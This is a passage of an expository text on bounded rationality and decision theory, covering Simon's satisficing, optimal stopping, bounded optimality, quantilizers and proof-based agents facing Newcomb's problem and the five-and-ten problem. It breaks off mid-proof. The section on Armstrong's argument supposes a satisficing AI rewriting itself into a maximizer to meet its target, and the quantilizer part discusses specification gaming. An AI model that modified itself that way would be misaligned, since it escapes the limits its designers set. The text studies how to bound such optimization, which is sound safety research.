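1. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it should be indifferent between their difference and nothing. So it is indifferent between T − S and nothing, and between S − V and nothing.
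2. Since it is indifferent between each of these gambles and nothing, it is indifferent between T − S and S − V.
3. By the principle in step 1, it is indifferent between (T − S) − (S − V) and nothing.
4. But (T − S) − (S − V) = T + V − 2S = 1 in every state, and the agent should prefer a certain gain of 1 to nothing.

Meacham rejects step 2. In this proof, "indifferent" means only that the agent prefers neither option, and the options may be unranked rather than tied. Step 2 assumes that if the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, then it has none between X and Z. This assumption fails for the bets on event E, where D is unranked against both A and B, yet A is better than B. Similarly, let N be the double-or-nothing game. T − S and N − S are both unranked against doing nothing, because each mixes ever larger gains with ever larger losses, yet T − S stochastically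 dominates N − S and is better by 1/2.

The reply works, but it means that an agent using Meacham's theory cannot always compare two options by evaluating the difference between their payoffs as a gamble, which is how maximality and relative expectation theory work. The theory ties T and S exactly, but it does not rank the gamble T − S, which pays what the agent would gain or lose by holding T instead of S, against doing nothing. The proof also shows that any theory that keeps stochastic equivalence and the other assumptions must leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor tied.

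It may be possible to close other gaps. In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) shows that the proposed extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even when the correct ranking seems obvious. Meacham gives a pair of options that difference minimizing leaves unranked. One pays nothing. In the other, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, on the nth toss, and one more toss decides whether the player wins or loses 2ⁿ⁺¹. The theory permits either option, and it permits every option if the agent has no defined comparisons at all.

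## Satisficing and the cost of deliberation

An agent that cannot rank its options can often still check whether one of them reaches a fixed threshold and, if so, choose it. Herbert Simon built a theory of decision on this kind of check in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and named it *satisficing* in 1956.

### Simon's model

Simon saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity make the calculations that standard theory requires. In the simplest version of the alternative, every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. The boundary is the seller's *aspiration level*. The agent then does the following:

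1. It examines its options one at a time.
2. It takes the first option that reaches the aspiration level, and stops.
3. Over a series of choices, it raises the level if satisfactory options are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find.

A seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. But Simon points out that the seller may not be able to choose between them, because offers may come in sequence and the seller may have to accept or reject each one before seeing the next.

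Under Simon's rule, an agent accepts an option with several possible outcomes only if all of them are satisfactory. The agent needs no probabilities for this, and any option that passes is guaranteed to have a satisfactory outcome. A satisficer that demands a formal proof applies the same test with a stricter standard of evidence. The rule can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ continuations. By looking only for a move that leads to clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

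If the search finds no satisfactory option, the agent's aspiration level can fall until some option becomes satisfactory, or the agent can keep its level and look for options it had not considered. Simon describes an agent as more persistent the more it relies on looking for new options.

In the 1956 paper, Simon asked how simple an agent's choice mechanisms could be while producing behavior that looks adaptive. He imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food and then walks to it, never comparing two routes. If the animal has a 10% chance of spotting food on each move and can survive 100 moves without eating, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

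### What an optimizer needs to know

The theory of *optimal stopping* treats the same kind of search as a maximization problem. Suppose each offer is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each draw costs 0.02, and the agent can accept only one offer. Let v be the net value of continuing to search under the best possible rule. The agent should accept an offer above v and reject an offer below it. One more draw costs 0.02 and leaves the agent with the new offer or with v, whichever is larger, so

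v = −0.02 + v + (1 − v)²/2.

The last term is the average amount by which an offer exceeds v. An offer exceeds v with probability 1 − v, and when it does, the excess averages (1 − v)/2. Solving the equation gives (1 − v)² = 0.04, so v = 0.8. One offer in five is above 0.8, so the agent makes five draws on average. The offer it accepts averages 0.9, and subtracting 0.1 for the draws leaves a net value of 0.8.

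Other thresholds do worse, but not all by the same amount:

| Threshold | Average number of draws | Average accepted offer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

Anything from 0.6 to 0.9 is nearly as good as the optimum. Aiming far too high is much more expensive than aiming too low.

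To find the threshold of 0.8, the agent had to know the cost of a draw and the whole distribution of offers. Simon works through a similar calculation for the house seller. The best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day and the seller sets all later prices optimally. The seller can compute these prices by working backward from a final day, but only with nearly complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. In Simon's own account, the seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price, without calculating any probabilities.

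Suppose an agent starts with an acceptance level of 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 after each rejection. If offers are uniform between 0 and 1, as before, it nets about 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the optimizer. If they actually lie between 0 and 0.5, it nets 0.22, compared with a best possible net value of about 0.36, which is also the best threshold. An agent that sticks to a threshold of 0.8 never accepts anything and keeps paying for draws.

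An optimizer could guard against this by assigning probabilities to many possible distributions and updating them as offers arrive. That calculation is harder, and the agent needs a source for the initial probabilities. Simon's agent also needs some information, because a rule that starts at 0.9 and falls in steps of 0.1 would be unsuitable for offers in the thousands.

### Learning where to set the level

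Recent work studies aspiration levels in *bandit problems*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it does not know. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze an agent that scores each option by

(share of past trials spent on the option) × (its average reward so far − aspiration level)

and picks the highest score. Suppose it has tried option A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.4. At a level of 0.45, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. At a level of 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent tries B, despite its worse record. The agent exploits a familiar option once it is good enough, and explores unfamiliar ones as long as nothing is.

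In simulations with eight options, Shinriki and colleagues measured regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. When they fixed the level at 1, which no option could reach, the algorithm never settled on an option and regret grew at a steady rate. A version that lowered its level in response to the evidence had less regret and did better than SAT-UCB⁺, an earlier satisficing method.

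Earlier work had proved that total regret stays finite if the level lies between the average rewards of the two best options. Only the best option then meets the level, so satisficing is the same as maximizing. But to set the level there deliberately, a designer would need to know roughly what the two best options are worth, which is much of what the agent is trying to find out. The proof does not cover a level that changes.

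An agent may accept a lower level because it is easier to learn. In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) build agents on the principle that satisfactory behavior can take less data to learn than optimal behavior. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes how to revise a level in a principled way as an open problem, especially for an agent that has to weigh speed, safety and quality against each other. An agent that lowers its level too readily settles for too little, but it may hold out for something impossible if it never lowers it.

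### The value of a computation

Thinking takes time and energy, just as drawing offers does. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own value. The *value of a computation* is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after the computation, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of computing.

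A computation is worth its cost only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose option A is worth 0.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.9. B averages 0.55, so without further thought the agent takes B. If it first computes B's exact value, it will take A when B is worth 0.2 and B when it is worth 0.9, which averages 0.7. The computation therefore gains 0.15, and at a cost of 0.05 its net value is 0.10. But if A were worth only 0.1, the agent would take B whatever it found out, so the same computation would have a net value of −0.05.

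The search problem fits this definition. Suppose the agent can keep an offer while it draws another. With an offer of 0.7 in hand, one more draw gains 0.3²/2 = 0.045 on average, which is more than its cost of 0.02. With 0.9 in hand, the average gain is only 0.005, and with 0.8 it equals the cost.

An agent can apply this idea step by step. It performs the computation with the highest estimated net value, repeats this until no computation has a positive net value, and then acts. But valuing one computation at a time can make the agent stop too early. Suppose A is worth 0.5, and B is worth 1 if two independent facts both hold and 0 otherwise. Each fact has a probability of one half, so B has an expected value of 0.25. Checking one fact can raise that to 0.5 at most, which only ties with A, so the agent sees no gain in a single check and chooses A without checking either fact. Checking both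 would reveal a quarter of the time that B is worth 1, for an average gain of 0.125.

### Bounded optimality

In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed optimizing whole programs rather than single computations. Given a machine, a set of environments and a utility function, a program is *bounded optimal* if no other program on that machine achieves a higher expected utility in those environments. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so slow thinking counts against it. One of their examples is an automated mail sorter, for which a very accurate method of reading addresses is useless if it takes too long.

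A bounded optimal program need not compare expected utilities. On a slow machine, the best program might be a table of fixed responses or a satisficer with a falling aspiration level. Not every program is acceptable on a slow machine, however, because each machine has a best achievable score and a program can fall short of it.

The exact optimum is usually too hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker property. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if speeding up its machine by some constant factor lets it do at least as well as the best program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists judge algorithms in a similar way when they ignore constant factors in running time.

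### Expected utility as a standard and as a procedure

A bounded optimal program can maximize expected utility without calculating it because maximizing expected utility can be a standard for judging choices as well as a procedure for making them. As a standard, which is how James Joyce understands it, it determines which choice is best given the agent's beliefs and values. As a procedure, it requires the agent to calculate expected utilities before choosing. Simon draws a related distinction in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behavior is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in its circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

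*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, illustrates this with an agent who can turn left, turn right, or work out which is better. Suppose left is worth 5, right is worth 3, and working it out reduces the payoff by 0.5. The third option then yields 4.5, which is less than turning left at once, so an agent who calculates first violates the standard of maximizing expected utility. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would have the same problem.

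This doesn't much help an agent that doesn't know which way is worth 5. Guessing yields 4 on average, so it should calculate. The ideal agents of standard theory never have to choose between guessing and calculating, because they already know everything that follows from their evidence. The standard leaves open how any real agent should decide. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) similarly argues that decision theory, understood as an abstract mathematical theory, is not yet a theory of rational choice, that is, of how an agent should go about deciding.

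Satisficing conflicts with expected utility only if we treat both as procedures for choosing or both as standards for judging choices. A person can accept that the $25,000 sale is better and still use a rule that will sometimes miss it. Habits, plans and rules of thumb can all be ways to choose well by the standard of expected utility without much deliberation. Whether a given rule achieves this depends on the environment, as the falling aspiration level showed.

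### The regress objection

Suppose an agent tries to deliberate for exactly as long as deliberation is worthwhile. It then has to estimate the value of further computation. Making that estimate also takes time and computation, so the agent should first decide whether to make it, and that decision requires another estimate of the same kind. If every step of reasoning needs a prior decision that the step is worth taking, the agent never begins.

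One way to avoid the regress is to deny that a step needs prior approval. If expected utility is a standard, an agent can deliberate for a sensible amount of time without calculating that amount, just as the musician can play the right note. The agent follows some top-level rule, which is good or bad depending on how well the agent does by following it. The regress arises only if the agent must apply the standard as a procedure to everything it does, including applying the procedure.

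Simon's agent has such a rule. It sets its aspiration level based on its past successes and failures, without trying to work out the best amount of searching. Simon accepts that we could define an optimal degree of persistence if payoffs and search costs had a common measure, but argues that the agent generally does not know these costs. An agent may have a hierarchy of rational mechanisms, in which one adjusts another, and the theorist should make clear which level they are discussing. The hierarchy can be finite because the top mechanism does not need another one above it.

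Engineers do something similar. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes AI systems with a meta-decision process that sets how precisely to compute, using more effort when more is at stake. This works because the process takes much less computation than the computations it controls, so little is lost by running it without first working out whether to.

Bounded optimality handles the regress by moving the optimization from the agent to a designer, who looks for a good program for the agent to run. The designer must still decide how long to search, but may be able to spread the effort over millions of uses.

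These replies show that an agent can deliberate sensibly without an infinite series of decisions, but not that any particular stopping rule is good. In the search example, an agent that sets its threshold at 0.99 also avoids the regress but loses money. To defend a rule, we need a proof or a trial showing how it performs in the environments where the agent will use it.

### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

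A satisficer stops when it has enough, but Stuart Armstrong questioned whether this makes it less likely than a maximizer to go to extremes in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong's satisficer values paperclips and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine, so a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer can rewrite its own program and has a complicated plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be easier.

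The title is a little too strong for this argument. If remaining a satisficer also meets the target, both options are acceptable, and the agent's definition does not determine which one it takes. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the threshold for safety, because the threshold does not rule out the dangerous option.

A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer does have to become a maximizer to meet her target. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a fair coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or decline them and get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total would be (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would decline the 9 and get 10, so her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

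Sally's trouble comes from judging each choice separately. If she could commit at the start to declining the 9, she would not need to rewrite anything. The highest expected total any plan can reach in this game is 9, so an agent with that target has to make the same choices as a maximizer. With a target of 8.75, Sally could plan to toss another coin after winning, taking the 9 on heads and waiting for the 10 on tails.

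*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for planning in this way. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The agent works out which expected totals it can still reach from each state. It then chooses actions, at random if necessary, and sets a new target for each possible next state, so that the targets average to an acceptable total. In Sally's game, a target of 8.75 becomes 8 if she loses the toss and 9.5 if she wins. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible target, provided it has a correct model with finitely many states, none of which it can visit twice.

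The guarantee covers only averages. A plan with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of 10, so it also satisfies Armstrong's satisficer, although it almost certainly produces nothing. Dima and colleagues therefore apply separate safety criteria, which favor more conservative actions. They can do this because a non-maximizing goal leaves a choice among acceptable actions.

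We could also change the utility function. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which formalizes Simon's ideas in the proof-checking language Lean 4, represents an aspiration level by a function that is 1 for outcomes above the level and 0 for all others. The expected value of this function is the probability of exceeding the level, so the paperclip gamble is almost worthless. But an agent that takes the option with the highest expected value is still a maximizer, and it may keep counting its paperclips forever to raise its confidence that it has exceeded the level from 99.9% to 99.99%.

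### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit optimization, called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as how likely a human is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%.

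Carey (2019) defines the quantilizer exactly in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer takes a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and with probability 0 if a is below it. An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q.

A bound on harm follows directly. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of action a in ways that the utility function omits. The agent does not need to know c. Since no action is more than 1/q times as likely as before,

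expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

For example, suppose the trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions, one of which causes damage of 1,000 while the rest are harmless. Its expected damage is 1. If the damaging action has the highest expected utility, a maximizer is certain to take it, so its expected damage is 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 100 actions, so it has a 1% chance of taking the damaging one and its expected damage is 10, which is exactly the limit.

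Taylor also proved that if we know only that the average cost under the trusted distribution is low, no other rule with the same limit on expected cost achieves a higher expected utility than quantilization. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. No action becomes more than N times as likely, so with N = 10 the bound on expected cost is the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

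Quantilizing also weakens Armstrong's argument, because building a maximizer may be a good way to meet a threshold but is not a good way to draw at random from a trusted distribution. If a human would build a maximizer with probability one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would build one with probability at most one in 100,000.

The bound assumes that the utility function omits only harms. If it omits both large harms and large benefits, the trusted distribution may do well on average because the two cancel out, while its top 10% contains most of the harms and few of the benefits. Carey shows that if the omitted harms and benefits are both unbounded, only copying the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

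Carey also tested quantilizers on a driving task, a walking task and a pinball game, each with a stated reward that differed from the designer's real goal. In all three, the quantilizers outperformed agents trained to maximize the stated reward. Compared with simple imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at walking, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. Training may explain part of the gap between theory and practice, since the agents learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the distribution in the definition of a quantilizer.

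Repeated decisions also weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in sequence, each can become ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Actions that are each ordinary can therefore add up to a very unusual plan. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the original bound, but there may be too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of the repeated problem, assuming that costs are independent.

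## Agents that search for proofs about their own actions

A satisficer checks options against a threshold and a quantilizer ranks them, so both need some information about what each option leads to. In the examples so far, a table of outcomes or a series of offers has supplied that information. An agent that is part of its own world has to work out the consequences of its actions itself. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev proposed that it could do so by searching for proofs.

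### A world that contains the agent

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic because these agents exist outside their environment and affect it only through fixed channels, like a person playing a video game. The player can consider each possible move in turn. But a deterministic program inside a deterministic world will take exactly one action, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that it is not obvious how to describe a world in which the program takes a different action.

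Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) models the world and the agent as programs. The world, U(), takes no input and returns a utility. The agent, A(), returns an action, and U runs it as a subroutine one or more times. A has the source code of both programs and can obtain its own by quining. Nothing is random or hidden, so the only thing the agent doesn't know is what follows from the code. The task is to write a single A that makes U return as high a utility as possible in many different worlds. The model builds on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent asks what would follow if its own algorithm always behaved in a certain way.

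Newcomb's problem is the standard test case. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). As a program, this is:

```
def U():
    clear = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
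    return opaque + clear
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. U returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1, and 1,000 if A returns 2.

Philosophers disagree about the original problem. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque one. This argument does not apply to the program, where the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same function and always match. The program shows which output is best when the prediction is perfect, but not what to do when the predictor has weaker evidence.

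### Why the action is not an input

It would seem simpler to write the world as a function of the action and compare its values. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains what goes wrong. Suppose the predictor uses another program, B, which has different code from A but always gives the same output. With the action as an input, Newcomb's problem becomes:

```
def V(action):
    clear = 1000
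    opaque = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0
    if action == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

An agent that varies only the input treats B's output as fixed. Whatever the opaque box contains, V(2) is then 1,000 more than V(1), so the agent takes both boxes. But the agent's decision also affects B's output. B outputs 2 as well, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets only $1,000.

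Nesov's remedy is to replace the input with A(), which gives a program with no inputs, and to let the agent work out how the result depends on its action. If the agent can prove that A() = B(), it will take the prediction into account.

Commenters on Slepnev's post suggested a shortcut in which the agent runs U twice, replacing A first with a program that always returns 1 and then with one that always returns 2, and chooses the action with the better result. This works if the agent can find every place where its decision matters. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts that a similar substitution would evaluate actions correctly in an extensional problem, where the outcome depends only on the action taken. The paper still uses proofs because it aims to study agents that can recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction. A copy may be hard to recognize any other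 way, for example if it is written in a different programming language.

### The basic proof search

Slepnev's agent does the following:

1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length.
2. It notes every proven sentence of the form A()=a → U()=u, where a is a particular action and u a particular number.
3. It returns the action with the largest u.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can assume that A()=1 and follow the code of U. The opaque box then contains 1,000,000 and U returns that amount, which proves A()=1 → U()=1000000. If the agent assumes that A()=2, the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000, which proves A()=2 → U()=1000. Both proofs are short, and neither requires the agent to examine its own code. Since 1,000,000 is larger, the agent takes one box.

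Suppose the search also found a proof that assigns a larger number to taking both boxes, and the agent took both. Then A()=2 would be true and U() would be 1,000. If PA is sound, 1,000 is the only value it could prove for taking both boxes. The agent would therefore have chosen an action with the number 1,000 over one with the number 1,000,000, which its program rules out. So the agent takes one box, provided that the length limit allows the proof about action 1.

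By the same reasoning, in any world where the search finds at least one such sentence, the agent receives exactly the largest number it found. The agent has to complete the search for this to hold, because if it stopped at the first value it found for each action, a spurious proof could mislead it.

The guarantee covers only the action that the agent takes. Since A()=2 is false, the implication A()=2 → U()=1000 would be true with any other number in place of 1000. One commenter pointed out that Slepnev's argument therefore doesn't show what the agent would have received by acting differently.

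The agent can reason about taking both boxes even though its code already determines that it will take one. PA can prove A()=1 by tracing A's entire run, but that proof must exceed the length limit or fall only a few lines short of it. If it were shorter, a few more lines would prove A()≠2, and then A()=2 → U()=2000000, since anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. Slepnev offers this as an account of what it means to say that a deterministic agent "could" act differently. The account covers only the agent's own actions, not claims such as "the sky could have been green".

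### Satisficers, maximizers and meliorizers

A proof-based agent does not have to compare all its actions. Fallenstein (2013) distinguishes agents by what they must prove before they act, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. In the table, t, m, n and each nₐ are particular numbers.

| Agent | What it must prove | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer with threshold t | A()=a → U()≥t, for some action a | Takes a |
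| Maximizer | A()=a → U()=nₐ, for every action a | Takes the action with the largest nₐ |
| Meliorizer with fallback a₀ | A()=a → U()=m and A()=a₀ → U()=n, for some other action a, with m > n | Takes a instead of a₀ |

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. The satisficer is a special case whose goal is a utility of at least t. In Newcomb's problem, a satisficer with a threshold of 500 may take either action, because both provably reach 500. With a threshold of 5,000 it can justify only taking one box, and with a threshold of 2,000,000 it can justify neither action.

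The satisficer relies only on a sentence about the action it takes. Taking that action makes the sentence's condition true, so if PA is sound, the agent reaches its threshold. The maximizer and the meliorizer also rely on sentences about actions they do not take, which exposes them to spurious proofs.

Fallenstein observes that a realistic agent usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. A meliorizer instead searches for a limited time for an action it can prove is better than its fallback, and keeps the fallback if it finds none. If its fallback is to take both boxes, the two short proofs from Newcomb's problem are enough to make it switch to one. The fallback's value serves as the threshold, so nobody has to choose one. But the agent must prove something about the fallback just before abandoning it, so it shares the maximizer's weakness. Arbital's *Other-izing*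 treats finding a better approach than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing for an agent with limited resources as an open problem.

An agent can also choose an action by comparing lower bounds on utility. This helps when utilities are real numbers, because no algorithm can detect every tie between their exact values. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) proposes searching for a fixed time for proofs of sentences of the form A()=a → U()≥u, where u is a fraction, and taking the action with the highest u. If PA is sound, the agent receives at least the highest bound it has proved for any action. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves a bound of 1,000,000 for action 1, so the agent receives at least that much, which is possible only by taking one box. The agent may still miss a better action if the search ends before finding a high enough bound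 for it.

A commenter preferred finding an upper and a lower bound for each action and waiting until the intervals no longer overlapped. The original poster replied that this can go wrong even if PA is sound. If the agent quickly proved A()≠1, it could conclude that taking one box yields between 0 and 0, and take both boxes for $1,000. The objection is good because an upper bound on an action becomes vacuously true when the agent rejects that action. Another commenter pointed out that the chicken rule would prevent this. That leaves a choice between lower bounds with a time limit and intervals with an extra rule.

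### When the search finds nothing

Slepnev did not specify in the original post what the agent should do if it finds no proof, but suggested in the comments that it take a random action or return zero. The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) takes the first action on its list, and a meliorizer takes its fallback. The default can greatly affect the payoff. For example, the satisficer with a threshold of 2,000,000 gets $1,000,000 if it defaults to taking one box and $1,000 if it defaults to taking both.

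The agent may find no proof because the length limit is too short or because PA is too weak. Soares and Fallenstein expect trouble when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. They also expect it in worlds with chance events, where an action may not guarantee any one outcome.

Some worlds also reward an agent for having particular code rather than for what it does. Slepnev does not consider such worlds a good test of a decision procedure, since for any procedure someone can design a world in which it does badly. For a later version of the model, Slepnev hoped that the worlds where the agent finds all the proofs it needs would roughly match the extensional problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but admitted having no strong argument for this.

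One commenter proposed filling the gaps with assumptions. The agent would look for proofs of "if X and A()=a, then U()=u", where X is an unproven assumption, and give more weight to values that rest on shorter assumptions. Slepnev replied that X could be a contradiction, and the commenter conceded the point. A contradiction implies every value of u, however large, so the estimate would be useless.

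### Time limits and halting oracles

A limit on proof length guarantees that the search ends, so a computer could run the agent. It would still be too slow to be practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev objected in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that the limit is a "magic constant" that the world program does not determine. Without a limit, though, the agent would search forever if no proof existed, and it could never tell whether a better proof was still to come.

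Slepnev and Nesov therefore gave the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given program halts. To find out whether PA proves a sentence, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches for a proof and halts if it finds one. If the oracle answers "no", the agent learns that no proof of any length exists, which it could never establish by ordinary searching.

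Soares and Fallenstein use such an oracle to define an agent for problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its actions in turn and takes the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome.

Consider an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 3. It finds none, because cooperating can't yield 3, and if the agent defects, so does the copy. It then looks for a proof that some action yields 2, and finds one for cooperating, because the copy will cooperate as well. An agent that treated the copy's choice as fixed would defect, since defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does.

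According to Slepnev, the use of the oracle is not circular because the agent asks it only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs, and never whether A or U halts. This matters because an oracle for ordinary programs cannot be expected to answer questions about programs that consult it, as A and U now do. The proofs concern A and U, but for Newcomb's problem PA needs very few assumptions about the oracle, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

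Nobody can build a halting oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein defend using one by saying that they are defining what it means to choose the best action, not proposing a practical algorithm. The oracle alone doesn't block spurious proofs, so Slepnev and Nesov's agent follows the chicken rule before it compares actions. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev tries to do without both the length limit and the oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) connects the oracle model to provability logic.

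### Comparing actions without naming their values

All the agents so far have to prove something about particular numbers, which can be more than the choice requires. Suppose U runs a very long computation with result h, then returns h + 1 if A()=1 and h if A()=2. Action 1 is clearly better, just as a halting ticket plus 10 cents is better than the ticket alone. But the basic agent has to determine h before it can prove a value for either action, and if this takes a proof longer than its limit, it can't prove either value.

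In a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev asked whether an agent could avoid naming specific utility values. For example, it might prove that if taking one box leads to some unknown utility, then taking both leads to less. Slepnev added that this exact form didn't seem to work, without explaining why, and wondered whether a similar form might work or whether there was an impossibility theorem.

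The trouble appears when we write the sentence in PA, with "if" as the formal conditional:

for every x, if (A()=1 → U()=x), then (A()=2 → U()<x).

If A()=1, then A()=2 is false, so the second conditional is true, which makes the whole sentence true. If A()=2, then A()=1 → U()=x is true for every x, including the actual value of U(). For that x, the sentence requires U() to be less than itself, so it is false. If there are only two actions, the sentence is therefore equivalent to A()≠2 and contains no information about utilities.

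An agent that acted on this sentence could do very badly. If it takes action 1 whenever PA proves the sentence, then a proof would lead it to take action 1, which would make the sentence true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence, and the agent takes action 1 even if action 2 would give higher utility.

It would be too easy if the agent instead only had to prove that there are numbers x and y, with x greater than y, such that A()=1 → U()=x and A()=2 → U()=y. If A()=1, x can be the actual utility and y any smaller number. If A()=2, y can be the actual utility and x any larger number. The sentence is true in both cases, and so is the one that ranks the actions in the opposite order. A maximizer avoids this problem because it has to write out x and y, so it cannot use different numbers depending on which action it takes.

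PA can express what U returns, but not what U would have returned if the agent had acted differently. If the action were an input, the agent could prove U(1) > U(2) without calculating either side. But Nesov removed the input because comparing V(1) with V(2) leads the agent to take both boxes.

One compromise is to use a single utility value, u. The agent in Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) checks a proof supplied by another program and takes action a if the proof is valid and establishes that A()=a → U()=u and that A()≠a → U()≤u. Such a proof shows that a is best without giving a separate value for each alternative, although the second implication can still be proved spuriously. This approach does not help with the long computation, where even one value is hard to find.

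The agent could also refer to a value by a description, such as "the result of this computation". If h is the value described, PA easily proves A()=1 → U()=h+1, A()=2 → U()=h and h+1 > h, whatever h is. But the descriptions must not depend on the agent's action. Otherwise x could be "U() if the agent takes action 1, and U() + 1 if it takes action 2", with a matching description for y, and every action would again beat every other. Banning descriptions that mention A would not prevent this, because a description could instead mention a program like Nesov's B, which always matches the agent's choice without containing any of its code.

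## Spurious proofs and the rules that block them

A proof-based agent that compares its actions relies on conditionals about actions it will not take, and these are true whatever outcome they state. A spurious proof can therefore make a good action look bad. The agent avoids the action because of the proof, but the proven statement is true only because the agent avoids the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

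An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that gets this wrong. In outline, the two programs are:

```
def U():
    return A()

def A():
    search, up to some limit, for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y:
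        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is worth more, yet it takes the 5 if the limit is high enough. To see why, let P be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)".

1. U returns whatever A returns, so PA ⊢ A()=5 → U()=5.
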